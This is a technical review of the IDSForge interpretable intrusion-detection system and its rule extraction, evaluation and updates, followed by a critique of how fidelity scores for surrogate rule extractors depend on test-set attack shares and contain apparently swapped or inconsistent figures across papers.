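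| Packet length (bytes) | Normal flows inside | Distribution loss | Density loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 475–565 | 10 | 4.85 | 0.0008 |
| 430–610 | 10 | 4.16 | 0.0016 |
| 340–700 | 10 | 3.47 | 0.0031 |
| 340–700 | 30 | 3.47 | 0.0010 |

Widening the box always lowers the distribution loss. It raises the density loss if the added space is empty, but lowers it if the space contains enough flows. A box should therefore grow through dense traffic and stop at the gaps.

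With the published weights, though, the two losses are far from balanced. Doubling the interval through empty space lowers the weighted distribution loss by about 0.17 and raises the weighted density loss by about 0.0006. The two effects cancel only when the volume per enclosed flow is 0.243/0.378 ≈ 0.64. No box has a volume above 1, so a box with two or more flows would keep growing. The interval loss also penalises width, but it would need an internal coefficient of about 45 to hold the example box at 0.12 by itself, and Fu and colleagues don't give the coefficient's value. Boxes that filled the whole space would detect nothing, so the program probably rescales the losses in a way the formulas omit.

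The count of enclosed flows is also approximate, because a whole-number count provides no usable gradient for training. Each flow instead has a partial membership that falls gradually towards zero around the box's limits. Fu and colleagues point out that this is accurate for flows at least 0.3 from every limit, but only a box at least 0.6 wide has room for such flows. In the example box, a flow at the centre counts as 0.36 of a flow. If the box had eight features and were 0.12 wide in each, that flow would count as 0.015.

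The IDSForge paper's explanation of the entropy loss contradicts the loss's formula. The paper says that margins become nearly uniform across features without this loss, but the loss is lowest when the margins are equal, so minimising it should make them more uniform.

Removing the density loss lowered F1 on CIC-IDS2017 the most, by 27.51 points. Removing the reconstruction, interval or entropy loss lowered it by about 9.5 points in each case. When the weight of the distribution loss was 0.12 or lower, the boxes broke into narrow fragments and F1 was at most 95.5%, compared with 99.65% at the default weight.

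### From two million boxes to 15,850 rules

The network outputs one box for each normal training flow. Fu and colleagues train on 90% of the roughly 2.27 million normal flows in CIC-IDS2017, which gives about two million boxes, many of them overlapping. The compiler groups the boxes by destination server and searches for a smaller set with the same union.

Finding the smallest set is NP-hard in general. Fu and colleagues therefore use Espresso, a program from the 1980s that simplifies logic circuits quickly but does not guarantee the minimum. It represents each limit as a yes-or-no variable, so "430 ≤ length < 610" becomes "at least 430 and not at least 610". Suppose a server has three rules:

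| Rule | Mean packet length | Forward packets |
|---|---|---|
| A | 430–610 | 9–22 |
| B | 500–700 | 9–22 |
| C | 430–700 | 15–30 |

Espresso enlarges a rule until it would accept something that no existing rule accepts. Rule A can grow to 700 bytes, because rule B already covers the added space, and then to 30 packets, because rule C covers the rest. The enlarged rule contains B and C, so Espresso deletes both, leaving

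IF 430 ≤ length < 700 AND 9 ≤ packets < 30 THEN benign

If rule C had ended at 610 bytes, rule A could not have grown in both directions, and two overlapping rules would have remained. Espresso also shrinks rules and then enlarges them in other directions. It stops when the number of rules no longer falls.

For CIC-IDS2017, IDSForge produces 15,850 rules, or about one for every 130 training flows. The reduction step removes only redundant boxes, so it can't lower the number needed to approximate a slanted boundary. Fu and colleagues plan to learn feature transformations so that fewer rules can cover correlated features.

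### Matching a flow and explaining an alert

The rules run in Suricata, a widely used program that inspects network traffic. To avoid testing every rule, an index called an R*-tree groups up to 32 nearby boxes, stores a larger box around each group, and groups those larger boxes in the same way. A lookup searches only the groups whose outer box contains the flow. If a single server had all 15,850 rules and the outer boxes did not overlap, a lookup would test about 80 boxes. Overlaps increase this number, and in the worst case a lookup tests every box.

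A flow that matches no rule triggers an alert, which lists the conditions the flow violates in the nearest rule. The distance to a rule is the largest violation on any one feature, in scaled units. For example, a flow with a mean packet length of 700 bytes and 40 forward packets exceeds the limits of the example rule by 90 bytes (0.06) and 18 packets (0.18), so the distance is 0.18. Another rule allows 900 to 1,200 bytes and 30 to 50 packets. The flow violates only its length condition, by 200 bytes, so the distance is 0.13. This second rule is nearer, so the alert lists a mean packet length below 900 bytes.

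The distance also measures how hard the alert is to evade. This flow would still be rejected if every change to its features were smaller than 0.13, but adding 200 bytes to its mean packet length would get it accepted. The ranking of rules depends on the scaling, as with the feature weights in Ano2Rule. One record with a length of 15,000 bytes would make the range ten times wider and every length violation look ten times smaller. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (Diop and Plantevit, 2026) lists features with such extreme values as a limitation of its box-based autoencoder, which uses the same kind of scaling.

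The smallest change is also not necessarily the easiest. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes this point about refused loans, where one applicant may find it easier to save money and another to change jobs. Similarly, an attacker may find it easier to pad packets than to send fewer.

Rudin also argues that a model with hundreds of rules can still explain a refusal with just one, if any matching rule is sufficient for refusal. The rules in IDSForge describe normal traffic, so one rule can explain why a flow was accepted, but an alert means that the flow failed every rule for its server. The nearest rule is sufficient evidence for an alert only because every other rule is at least as far from the flow, and the operator has to trust that the index found the nearest one.

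### Learning from false alarms

Normal traffic changes when a server gets new pages or services, and flows that fit no existing box then raise false alarms. When the false alarm rate on traffic that operators have checked exceeds 1%, an update begins for the affected server:

1. Draw 64 random points from each of the server's rules and decode them into artificial normal flows.
2. Retrain the network on these flows and the confirmed false alarms.
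3. Generate new boxes from the same flows.
4. Merge the new boxes with the old rules, and reduce the result with Espresso.

The artificial flows replace the original traffic, so the operator doesn't have to store it. In a test that began with Tuesday's normal traffic and continued with later days, precision fell by 19.48 points when Fu and colleagues updated only the rules, without retraining the network.

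Because the merge only adds boxes, every flow that the rules accepted before an update is still accepted afterwards. Operators have to delete any rule that lets an attack through or covers a service that no longer exists, because an update can't remove it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on trustworthy decisions about false alarms, since an attack that an operator mistakes for normal traffic becomes training data.

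Attacks hidden in the original training data pose the same danger, because each training flow gets a box. Fu and colleagues did not test this case. Diop and Plantevit found that their own network's average AUC fell from 0.833 to 0.751 when 5% of its training records were anomalies.

### Detection results

Fu and colleagues tested IDSForge on six public datasets against seven anomaly detectors and two supervised classifiers. ContraMTD, which compares each flow's behaviour with its wider pattern of interactions, was the best of the seven anomaly detectors on every dataset. The table gives F1 scores.

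| Dataset | IDSForge | ContraMTD | Better supervised classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 99.65% | 94.14% | 99.63% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 99.89% | 94.82% | 97.49% |
| CIC-UNSW-NB15 | 98.97% | 94.17% | 98.04% |
| TON-IoT | 99.48% | 93.42% | 98.36% |
| Kitsune | 99.15% | 92.19% | 97.69% |
| CICIoT2023 | 98.79% | 92.88% | 96.94% |

A detector trained only on normal traffic beat both classifiers on all six datasets, which is surprising because the classifiers were trained on labelled examples of the attacks.

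Fu and colleagues also updated IDSForge day by day on CIC-IDS2017. After Monday's update, which used traffic with no attacks, its F1 score on attacks from the whole week was 97.55%, and it rose to 99.65% by the end of the week. The classifiers reached only 78.57% and 63.29% after Tuesday, because they had not yet seen most of the attacks. The Monday result is good evidence that normal traffic alone can be enough for training.

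Over the same five days, the average "normalized volume" of a rule rose from 0.12 to 0.68. Fu and colleagues do not define the scale. If 1 stands for the whole feature space, the average rule accepted about two thirds of all possible flows by the end, which would be surprising for a detector that catches 99.64% of attacks.

In Suricata, F1 was 0.69 to 2.11 points lower than in the offline tests. The rules are the same, but Suricata calculates the features while packets are still arriving, so the example rule can't match before the ninth forward packet. The system handled 7.8 gigabits per second on an ordinary 16-core processor, with a median delay of 3.1 microseconds per packet.

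### What the scores depend on

IDSForge keeps separate rules for each server. A web server and a database server each have simpler traffic than the two combined, so this split alone should make the boundary easier to describe. Fu and colleagues attribute the weak performance of *Kitsune* partly to its single threshold for all traffic. However, they don't test an autoencoder with a separate threshold for each server, or IDSForge with a single rule set for all servers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the boxes and how much from the split.

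The other ablations don't settle this. Replacing the box-producing network with an ordinary variational autoencoder reduced F1 by 34.16 points. Keeping the network but using its reconstruction error instead of its rules reduced recall by 21.75 points. Fu and colleagues attribute the drop in recall to a global threshold, so that test changes both the form of the boundary and the split by server.

IDSForge's F1 also depends on its five loss weights. Across 256 random combinations, it ranged from 86.12% to 98.87%, with a median of 94.16%. The median is about the same as ContraMTD's score, and all 256 combinations did worse than the default. Fu and colleagues explain the default weights as a way to balance the gradients, but weights chosen for that purpose would be unlikely to also maximise F1. If they used attack data to choose the weights, the reported scores are probably too high, as with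 iGuard.

Half of each test set consists of attacks, far more than in ordinary traffic. On CIC-IDS2017, the rules flag 0.34% of normal flows. In a million flows including 1,000 attacks, they would raise about 3,400 false alarms and 996 real ones.

*Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists duplicated packets, wrongly constructed flows and labelling problems in the CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 datasets. According to *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), earlier work showed that such errors substantially change reported detection performance. Fu and colleagues calculated their eight features from the raw packets, which avoids some of these faults but does not correct the labels. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, IDSForge's predictions differ from the labels on only 0.11% of test flows. If more than 0.11% of those labels are wrong, IDSForge must be reproducing some of the errors.

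### Building rules in or explaining an existing detector

IDSForge has a fidelity of 100%, which Fu and colleagues describe as true by definition. The explanation and the detector are the same rule set, so they cannot disagree. A single rule that accepted all traffic would have the same fidelity and detect nothing, so the rules have to be judged by their detection results.

The guarantee is still valuable. Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box can never match it perfectly, because a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. If a surrogate is wrong about a tenth of the answers, a user can't tell whether a given explanation is wrong, and anyone looking for a fault has to check two models instead of one. In IDSForge, a bad condition in a rule is the actual cause of the error, and an operator who finds it can edit it.

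Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and understanding the results helped the team correct the data. Diop and Plantevit provide more recent support with an autoencoder that passes each record through 200 soft boxes. It had the best average rank among 23 methods on 48 datasets, although its lead over the next six was not statistically significant. But it flags records by reconstruction error, whereas in IDSForge the boxes alone determine the answer.

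Reading all 15,850 rules for CIC-IDS2017 would take 44 hours at ten seconds per rule. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes a model's size from the computation needed for one answer, and says that an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. SCD-Tree's 22 rules for an autoencoder on similar data give a better overview, though they only approximate the detector.

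There are also practical reasons to explain an existing detector. An operator may have bought it or be unable to retrain it, and past alerts still need explaining after it is replaced. Some detectors read raw bytes, and intervals over bytes mean little to people. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that approximate explanations can still help users understand a system and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Such explanations can also reveal serious faults. Trustee's three-split tree did not fully describe the VPN classifier, but it led the researchers to the recording error. Rudin concedes that even an explanation of the black box would have exposed a medical network's reliance on the word "portable" in X-ray images.

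There is a strong case for building the rules into a new detector that uses a few meaningful features, provided that they catch as many attacks as the alternatives at the same false alarm rate. Rudin proposes a similar test as a possible legal requirement, under which nobody could deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. If extracted rules detect attacks as well as the network they came from, they pass this test too, and the operator can use them without the network.

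## How the test set changes the fidelity score

Fu and colleagues also compared IDSForge with surrogates extracted from an ordinary autoencoder. On CIC-IDS2017, the surrogate built from LIME had a fidelity of 0.159. In 2023, Li and colleagues had reported 0.692 for the same kind of surrogate, detector and dataset. Both papers report the same TPR (78.89%) and TNR (0.14%) for this surrogate. The fidelity scores differ because the test sets contained different proportions of attacks.

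### Fidelity as a weighted average

Suppose a detector is always right. A surrogate then agrees with it on an attack only by flagging the attack, and on a normal input only by accepting it, so

fidelity = (attack share × TPR) + (normal share × TNR).

Real detectors make some errors, but the surrogate's fidelity and accuracy can differ only on inputs the detector gets wrong, so the formula is off by at most the detector's error rate. If the detector is wrong on 1% of the test set, the formula gives the fidelity to within 0.01.

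A rule set that flags nothing has a TPR of 0 and a TNR of 1. Two of the older methods that Li and colleagues applied to the isolation forest on CIC-IDS2017 produced such a rule set, and both had a fidelity of 0.126. Since these rules accept everything, their fidelity is the share of inputs that the detector accepts. The isolation forest therefore accepted 12.6% of the test inputs, and because it is rarely wrong, about 87% of the test inputs must have been attacks. On a test set with one attack per thousand inputs, the same rules would have a fidelity of 0.999 and still miss every attack.

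Li and colleagues don't report what share of their test set is attacks, and their dataset counts don't explain the 87%. Attacks make up 30% of the whole dataset, and would make up 68% of a test set containing all the attacks and the fifth of the normal records reserved for testing.

### One surrogate, two test sets

Solving the formula for the attack share gives (fidelity − TNR) / (TPR − TNR). For the LIME surrogate on CIC-IDS2017, the share is 0.6904/0.7875 ≈ 0.88 in 2023 and 0.1575/0.7875 = 0.20 in 2026. The 2023 share is close to the 87% from the isolation forest. The 2026 share matches the dataset as Fu and colleagues describe it, with 2.27 million normal flows and 0.56 million attacks. They state that they kept the original class ratio for this test.

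The other two datasets that the papers share show the same pattern.

| Dataset | TPR, both papers | TNR, both papers | Fidelity, 2023 | Fidelity, 2026 | Implied attack share, 2023 | Implied attack share, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 78.89% | 0.14% | 0.692 | 0.159 | 88% | 20% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 76.81% | 2.55% | 0.584 | 0.152 | 75% | 17% |
| TON-IoT | 79.39% | 0.27% | 0.697 | 0.134 | 88% | 17% |

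The LIME surrogate flags almost all normal traffic as attacks, so its fidelity to the detector appears fair when the test set is mostly attacks and very poor when it is mostly normal traffic.

The mix can also reverse the ranking of two methods. The next table applies the formula to rules for the autoencoder on CIC-IDS2017, assuming the detector makes no errors. The TPR and TNR come from Li and colleagues (2023) and, for SCD-Tree, from Zhang and colleagues (2024).

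| Rules | 87% attacks | 20% attacks | 0.1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ano2Rule | 0.952 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| SCD-Tree | 0.944 | 0.982 | 0.994 |
| LIME | 0.687 | 0.159 | 0.002 |
| Trustee | 0.464 | 0.875 | 0.997 |
| Flag nothing | 0.130 | 0.800 | 0.999 |

LIME beats Trustee only if attacks make up more than 71% of the test set. At 30%, the share in the dataset, Trustee would score about 0.82 and LIME 0.23. With one attack per thousand inputs, the two best extractors score lower than Trustee, and the rules that flag nothing score highest.

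The test set can also change the fidelity score within a single paper. In 2026, Li and colleagues added the CIC-IoT dataset, on which a rule set that flags nothing has a fidelity of 0.889 to the autoencoder. Ano2Rule detects 82% of the attacks and scores 0.927, less than 0.04 higher. LIME's surrogate, which flags nearly everything, scores 0.102.

Nearly all the published TPRs are multiples of 1/202, nearly all the TNRs are multiples of 1/1,798, and the fidelity scores are multiples of 1/2,000. This test set therefore seems to contain 2,000 inputs, of which 202, or 10.1%, are attacks, whereas Li and colleagues list the dataset as 41.49% attacks.

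### Exchanged columns in the 2026 table

If attacks make up 20% of the test set, the formula reproduces, to the last printed digit, all four fidelity scores that Fu and colleagues give for extracted surrogates on CIC-IDS2017. This match would normally require an autoencoder with almost no errors. It would also occur if Fu and colleagues calculated the fidelity scores from the TPR and TNR instead of comparing the surrogates directly with the autoencoder.

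For two of the surrogates, the TPR and TNR match earlier publications with the columns exchanged.

| Surrogate | Source | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee | Li and colleagues, 2023 | 38.44% | 99.81% |
| Trustee | Fu and colleagues, 2026 | 99.81% | 38.44% |
| SCD-Tree | Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | 93.60% | 99.37% |
| SCD-Tree | Fu and colleagues, 2026 | 99.37% | 93.60% |

The order matters a lot at this mix because normal traffic has four times the weight of attacks. In the original order, Trustee's fidelity would be 0.2 × 0.3844 + 0.8 × 0.9981 ≈ 0.88, but Fu and colleagues report 0.507. SCD-Tree's would be 0.98 rather than the reported 0.948.

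The column order also changes which kind of error the tree appears to make. Fu and colleagues found that a Trustee tree flagged more than 60% of the normal traffic, but this result depends on the exchanged columns. In the original order, the tree flags 0.2% of normal traffic and misses 62% of the attacks. Missing attacks is the more plausible failure, because the tree learned from data that the detector had labelled almost entirely normal.

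In the 2026 table for CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Trustee's TPR equals its 2023 TNR, and its TNR (51.57%) equals its 2023 fidelity. With the original TPR and TNR, its fidelity at a 17% attack share would be about 0.85, not 0.596. On TON-IoT, Trustee's columns are in the original order, but no single attack share fits the scores of all four surrogates. The scores imply about 17% attacks for LIME and LEMNA, which also fits simple models around individual inputs, but 95% to 97% for Trustee and SCD-Tree.

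Of the 24 rates that Fu and colleagues give for the extracted surrogates, 14 appear digit for digit in the 2023 and 2024 tables. Yet their paper describes a different setup, with eight features per flow instead of 80 or 30 and a different split into training and test data. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to agree this closely, so the matching rates probably come from the earlier papers, although Fu and colleagues do not say so.

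In the CIC-IoT results by Li and colleagues, Trustee's TPR and TNR for the one-class SVM must also be in the wrong columns. TPR should be a fraction of the 202 positives and TNR a fraction of the 1,798 negatives, but the listed TPR of 0.9967 is 1,792/1,798 and the listed TNR of 0.4356 is 88/202. This mistake is easy to make, and Zhang and colleagues also swap the names of the two rates when they define them.

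Trustee scores badly in the 2023 paper, in both 2026 papers and, with nearly identical figures, in the 2024 paper. The matching rows count as one experiment, so these are not four independent findings of failure. IDSForge's results do not depend on these rows. Its rules catch more than 99% of the attacks on all three datasets, whereas the Trustee tree, with its columns in the original order, catches at most 45%.

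### Scores that no accurate detector could produce

Some of the earlier baseline results have other problems. In 2023, Li and colleagues reported a TPR and TNR of 1.00 on all three datasets for the Trustee tree that imitates the one-class SVM. If a surrogate is always right, its fidelity equals the detector's accuracy. The reported fidelity is 0.539 on CIC-IDS2017, 0.362 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and 0.794 on TON-IoT, so the SVM would have to be wrong on nearly half the inputs in the first dataset and most of those in the second.

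The detector's AUC is at least 0.99 on each dataset, but AUC ignores the threshold, and a badly placed threshold can make an otherwise good detector inaccurate. However, Li and colleagues' own rules for the same detector on CIC-IDS2017 also have a TPR and TNR of 1.00, with a fidelity of 0.928. Two surrogates that are both right on practically every input must agree with the detector about equally often, so at least one of the two rows is wrong or comes from another test set.

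The paper's appendix defines recall as another name for the TPR, but the reported values often differ, which is a further reason for caution. For the autoencoder on CIC-IDS2017, the older extractor by Barbado and colleagues has a TPR of 0.0003 and a recall of 0.1027, and Trustee has a TPR of 0.384 and a recall of 0.648. Li and colleagues' own method has 0.9457 for both.

In the 2024 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, fidelity exactly equals TPR for all five baselines on KDD Cup 99 and for four of the five on the web pages. This would happen if the test set contained only attacks and the detector flagged them all. But only 2% of the web pages are malicious, and SCD-Tree's fidelity of 0.998 is consistent with that proportion.

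The fidelity scores for the baselines and SCD-Tree therefore don't seem to be on the same scale. The tree method by Bastani and colleagues catches 83.78% of the malicious pages and accepts all the normal ones. Its reported fidelity is 0.838, but with 2% malicious pages it should be about 0.997, almost the same as SCD-Tree's. Trustee flags almost nothing. Its reported fidelity is 0, but the formula gives about 0.98.

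LIME's results also changed between 2023 and 2024. For the autoencoder on CIC-IDS2017, LIME's TNR rose from 0.0014 to 0.9786 and its fidelity from 0.692 to 0.920, while Trustee's results changed by no more than 0.001. Zhang and colleagues don't explain what they did differently. The implementation apparently determines whether LIME flags nearly all normal traffic or almost none of it.

On CIC-IoT, the fidelity that Li and colleagues report for LIME appears to be its accuracy against the true labels rather than its agreement with the detector. LIME's surrogate for the autoencoder accepts only three of the 2,000 inputs. The rules that flag nothing have a fidelity of 0.889, so the autoencoder must flag 222 inputs, and LIME's fidelity must lie between 0.1095 and 0.1125. The reported value is 0.1015, which equals LIME's accuracy against the true labels. LIME's reported fidelity also equals its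 accuracy for the other three detectors.

The size of the newer extractors' lead in fidelity is unreliable, but this doesn't show that they are worse than the baselines. In most of the published rows, Ano2Rule and SCD-Tree have both a high TPR and a high TNR, while the baselines rarely have both.

### A close copy can lose what the network learned

Even a correct fidelity score on a suitable test set does not measure whether the surrogate has kept the useful part of the network. *Faithful to What?* tests this with a neural network that predicts medical insurance costs. The network explained 87% of the variation in the true costs, and a linear model fitted directly to those costs explained 78%. A linear surrogate fitted to the network's predictions explained 92% of the variation in those predictions but only 67% of the variation in the true costs.

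Much of the network's advantage evidently lay in the 8% of its output that the surrogate failed to reproduce. The surrogate also reproduces the network's errors and adds its own, so it can be worse than a model trained without the network.

A second experiment used California house prices. The network trained on middle-income districts, and the test set also included the richest tenth and the poorest tenth.

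| Test districts | Fidelity (R²) | Surrogate's prediction error minus the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% of incomes | about 0.65 | +0.199 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | +0.128 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | −0.086 |

Fidelity was almost the same in the middle and highest groups, but the surrogate predicted worse than the network in one and better in the other. A user who knew only the fidelity could not have told these cases apart.

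These linear models predict a number, so the figures don't apply to boxes. For yes-or-no answers, fidelity limits how much accuracy a surrogate can lose, but the limit is little help when attacks are rare, because the surrogate can miss every attack and still have a fidelity close to 1.

### What to report instead

The simplest improvement is to report fidelity separately for the inputs that the detector flags and the inputs that it accepts. The review by Dembinsky and colleagues cites earlier work that calculates fidelity per class for imbalanced data, taking the classes from either the true labels or the black box's outputs. The detector's outputs are the better choice for judging a copy of it, because overall fidelity is then exactly the average of the two figures, weighted by how often the detector gives each output. Readers can replace those weights with the rates in their own traffic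 to recalculate overall fidelity.

For example, suppose a rule set agrees with the detector on 95% of flagged inputs and 99% of accepted ones, and the detector flags 0.5% of an operator's traffic. On that traffic, the fidelity is 0.99. In a million flows, the rules flag 4,750 of the 5,000 that the detector flags, and 9,950 that the detector accepts. So about two thirds of the rules' alerts are ones the detector would not have raised.

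The mix of attacks also affects the score. If 90% of the attacks in a test set are floods, a surrogate can agree with the detector on 90% of the attacks by matching it only on floods, so reports should also give the agreement on flagged inputs separately for each type of attack.

Burger proposes comparing a surrogate with a simple reference, such as a constant answer. The skill score is 1 minus the surrogate's disagreement with the detector divided by the reference's, so a perfect copy scores 1 and a surrogate that only matches the reference scores 0. For Ano2Rule and the autoencoder on CIC-IoT, with rules that flag nothing as the reference, the skill is 1 − 0.0735/0.111 ≈ 0.34. This shows the improvement over the reference more clearly than the fidelity of 0.927. The score still depends on the mix of attacks and normal traffic, and it can be negative for useful rules when attacks are very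 rare, because it counts missed attacks and false alarms equally.

Agreement near the boundary is worth reporting separately. The ten-box rules for the diagonal band agree with the detector on 90.75% of the square. All their errors lie where the two features differ by between 0.05 and 0.15, a zone that covers 18% of the square and in which the rules wrongly accept 51% of inputs. If a test set has few inputs in that zone, these errors would barely affect the fidelity score, but an attacker who wants to stay close to normal traffic would aim for that zone.

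Burger measured this effect for a small neural network that separates two crescent-shaped groups of points. He chose 50 points where the network was almost undecided, fitted a logistic model to the network's answers around each, and tested it on new points nearby. The mean squared difference between the network's probabilities and the logistic model's was 0.109 within a distance of 0.3 of the chosen point, and 0.054 overall. Only 4.3% of the test points were that close, so the overall figure mostly reflected places where the network was easier to copy. The skill score was 0.26 near the chosen points and 0.74 overall.

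Testing near a boundary usually requires made-up inputs, which can be impossible. In another experiment with census records, Burger added random noise to five numerical features. About 73% of the altered records broke a physical constraint, mostly because a capital gain or loss became negative. Preserving the correlations between features did not help, but drawing from similar real records avoided the problem. For traffic data, a check for impossible inputs would reject flows whose mean packet size exceeds their maximum.

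Coverage and rule count help readers interpret the agreement. Coverage should be measured on normal records that the extractor has not seen, since a box drawn around the training records covers them automatically. More boxes can raise agreement, as they do for the diagonal band, so two extractors are comparable only if their rule counts are similar or both papers report them. Li and colleagues gave no rule counts in 2023, whereas Zhang and colleagues did.

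Finally, the test set should include later days and attacks that were not used to choose the settings. A random split puts flows from the same hour, and often from the same run of an attack tool, in both the training and test sets. The day-by-day experiment by Fu and colleagues avoids some of this overlap for detection, and splitting by day would also work for measuring fidelity. When a server gets a new service, its traffic may fall outside every extracted box while the detector still accepts it. Agreement on accepted inputs would then drop from one day to the next, even if a random split of the original week had shown almost no disagreement.
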